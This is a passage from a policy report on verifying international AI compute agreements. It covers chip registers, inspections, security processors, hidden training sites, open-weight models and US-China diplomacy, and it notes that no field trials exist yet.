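The time needed varies just as much. Scher and Thiergart expected new secure chips to take at least two years to develop and more than another year to make up most of the world's stock. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof box next to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and a year to install. Harack and colleagues thought simpler external devices could be ready after several months of concentrated work. A government that waits for a crisis before starting would have only inspectors, informants and the off switch. Export controls are a reason to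 start earlier, because the United States already wants to know where its exported chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that a later treaty could adopt.

More efficient training is a deeper problem. If developers learn to train the forbidden model with half the computing power, the skimming state needs five months instead of ten, and the hidden site needs only 2,500 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as training requires fewer chips. Monitoring known chips would remain effective for longer, because verifiers watch every one regardless of the size of the training run. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot prevent the development of a given ability forever, but see it as a way to gain time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those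 abilities spread widely.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a similar difficulty. A treaty could require tests before a developer publishes such a model, and verifiers could check its training, but they cannot get the copies back after publication. Adapting a copy on a few chips falls outside the main scope of the six-layer plan, although Baker and colleagues admit that small-scale use of a frontier model may still be dangerous.

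Political will affects all of these answers. Harack and colleagues state that without it AI computing will remain largely unverifiable. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, moved a little closer in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The November agreement concerns military AI, for which verification is least developed.

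Governments may refuse a limit on AI because they see no way to check it, and research can remove that reason for refusing. Sceptics can fairly say, however, that a good inspection plan does not make governments want to be inspected. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined what the United States and China could verify together, and the limits of doing so, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

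### Where verification could begin

States could start checking the number and location of declared chips almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart estimate that registers, physical counts and routine cameras would each take less than a year or two to set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology either. In an emergency, inspectors could check the power supply to confirm that a data centre had been switched off.

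Methods for verifying what chips are computing need more development. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to five years to develop ways of repeating parts of a declared training run, and two to five to develop security processors that monitor chips. Tests of a model's abilities need better science as well as better hardware.

All these estimates come from feasibility studies, not field trials. They describe how a method should work and cover only the forms of cheating that were foreseen. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and no state has tried to defeat a complete system. Nuclear safeguards also looked adequate on paper until 1991, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. In a useful trial, one team would hide forbidden work in a real data centre and another team, with no inside knowledge, would try to find it. Two allied governments could do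 this without a treaty.

For AI inside weapons and command systems, a state's own report may remain the only regular source of information. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting security processors into drones, but a state could stop cooperating at any moment, and nobody has worked out how to turn most arms control commitments into rules that a machine can check. Small-scale uses of AI will also be hard to verify, as will an army's use of a model it has copied out of a monitored data centre. Outsiders may occasionally obtain other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account or the wreckage of a drone, and they can compare it with the state's report.
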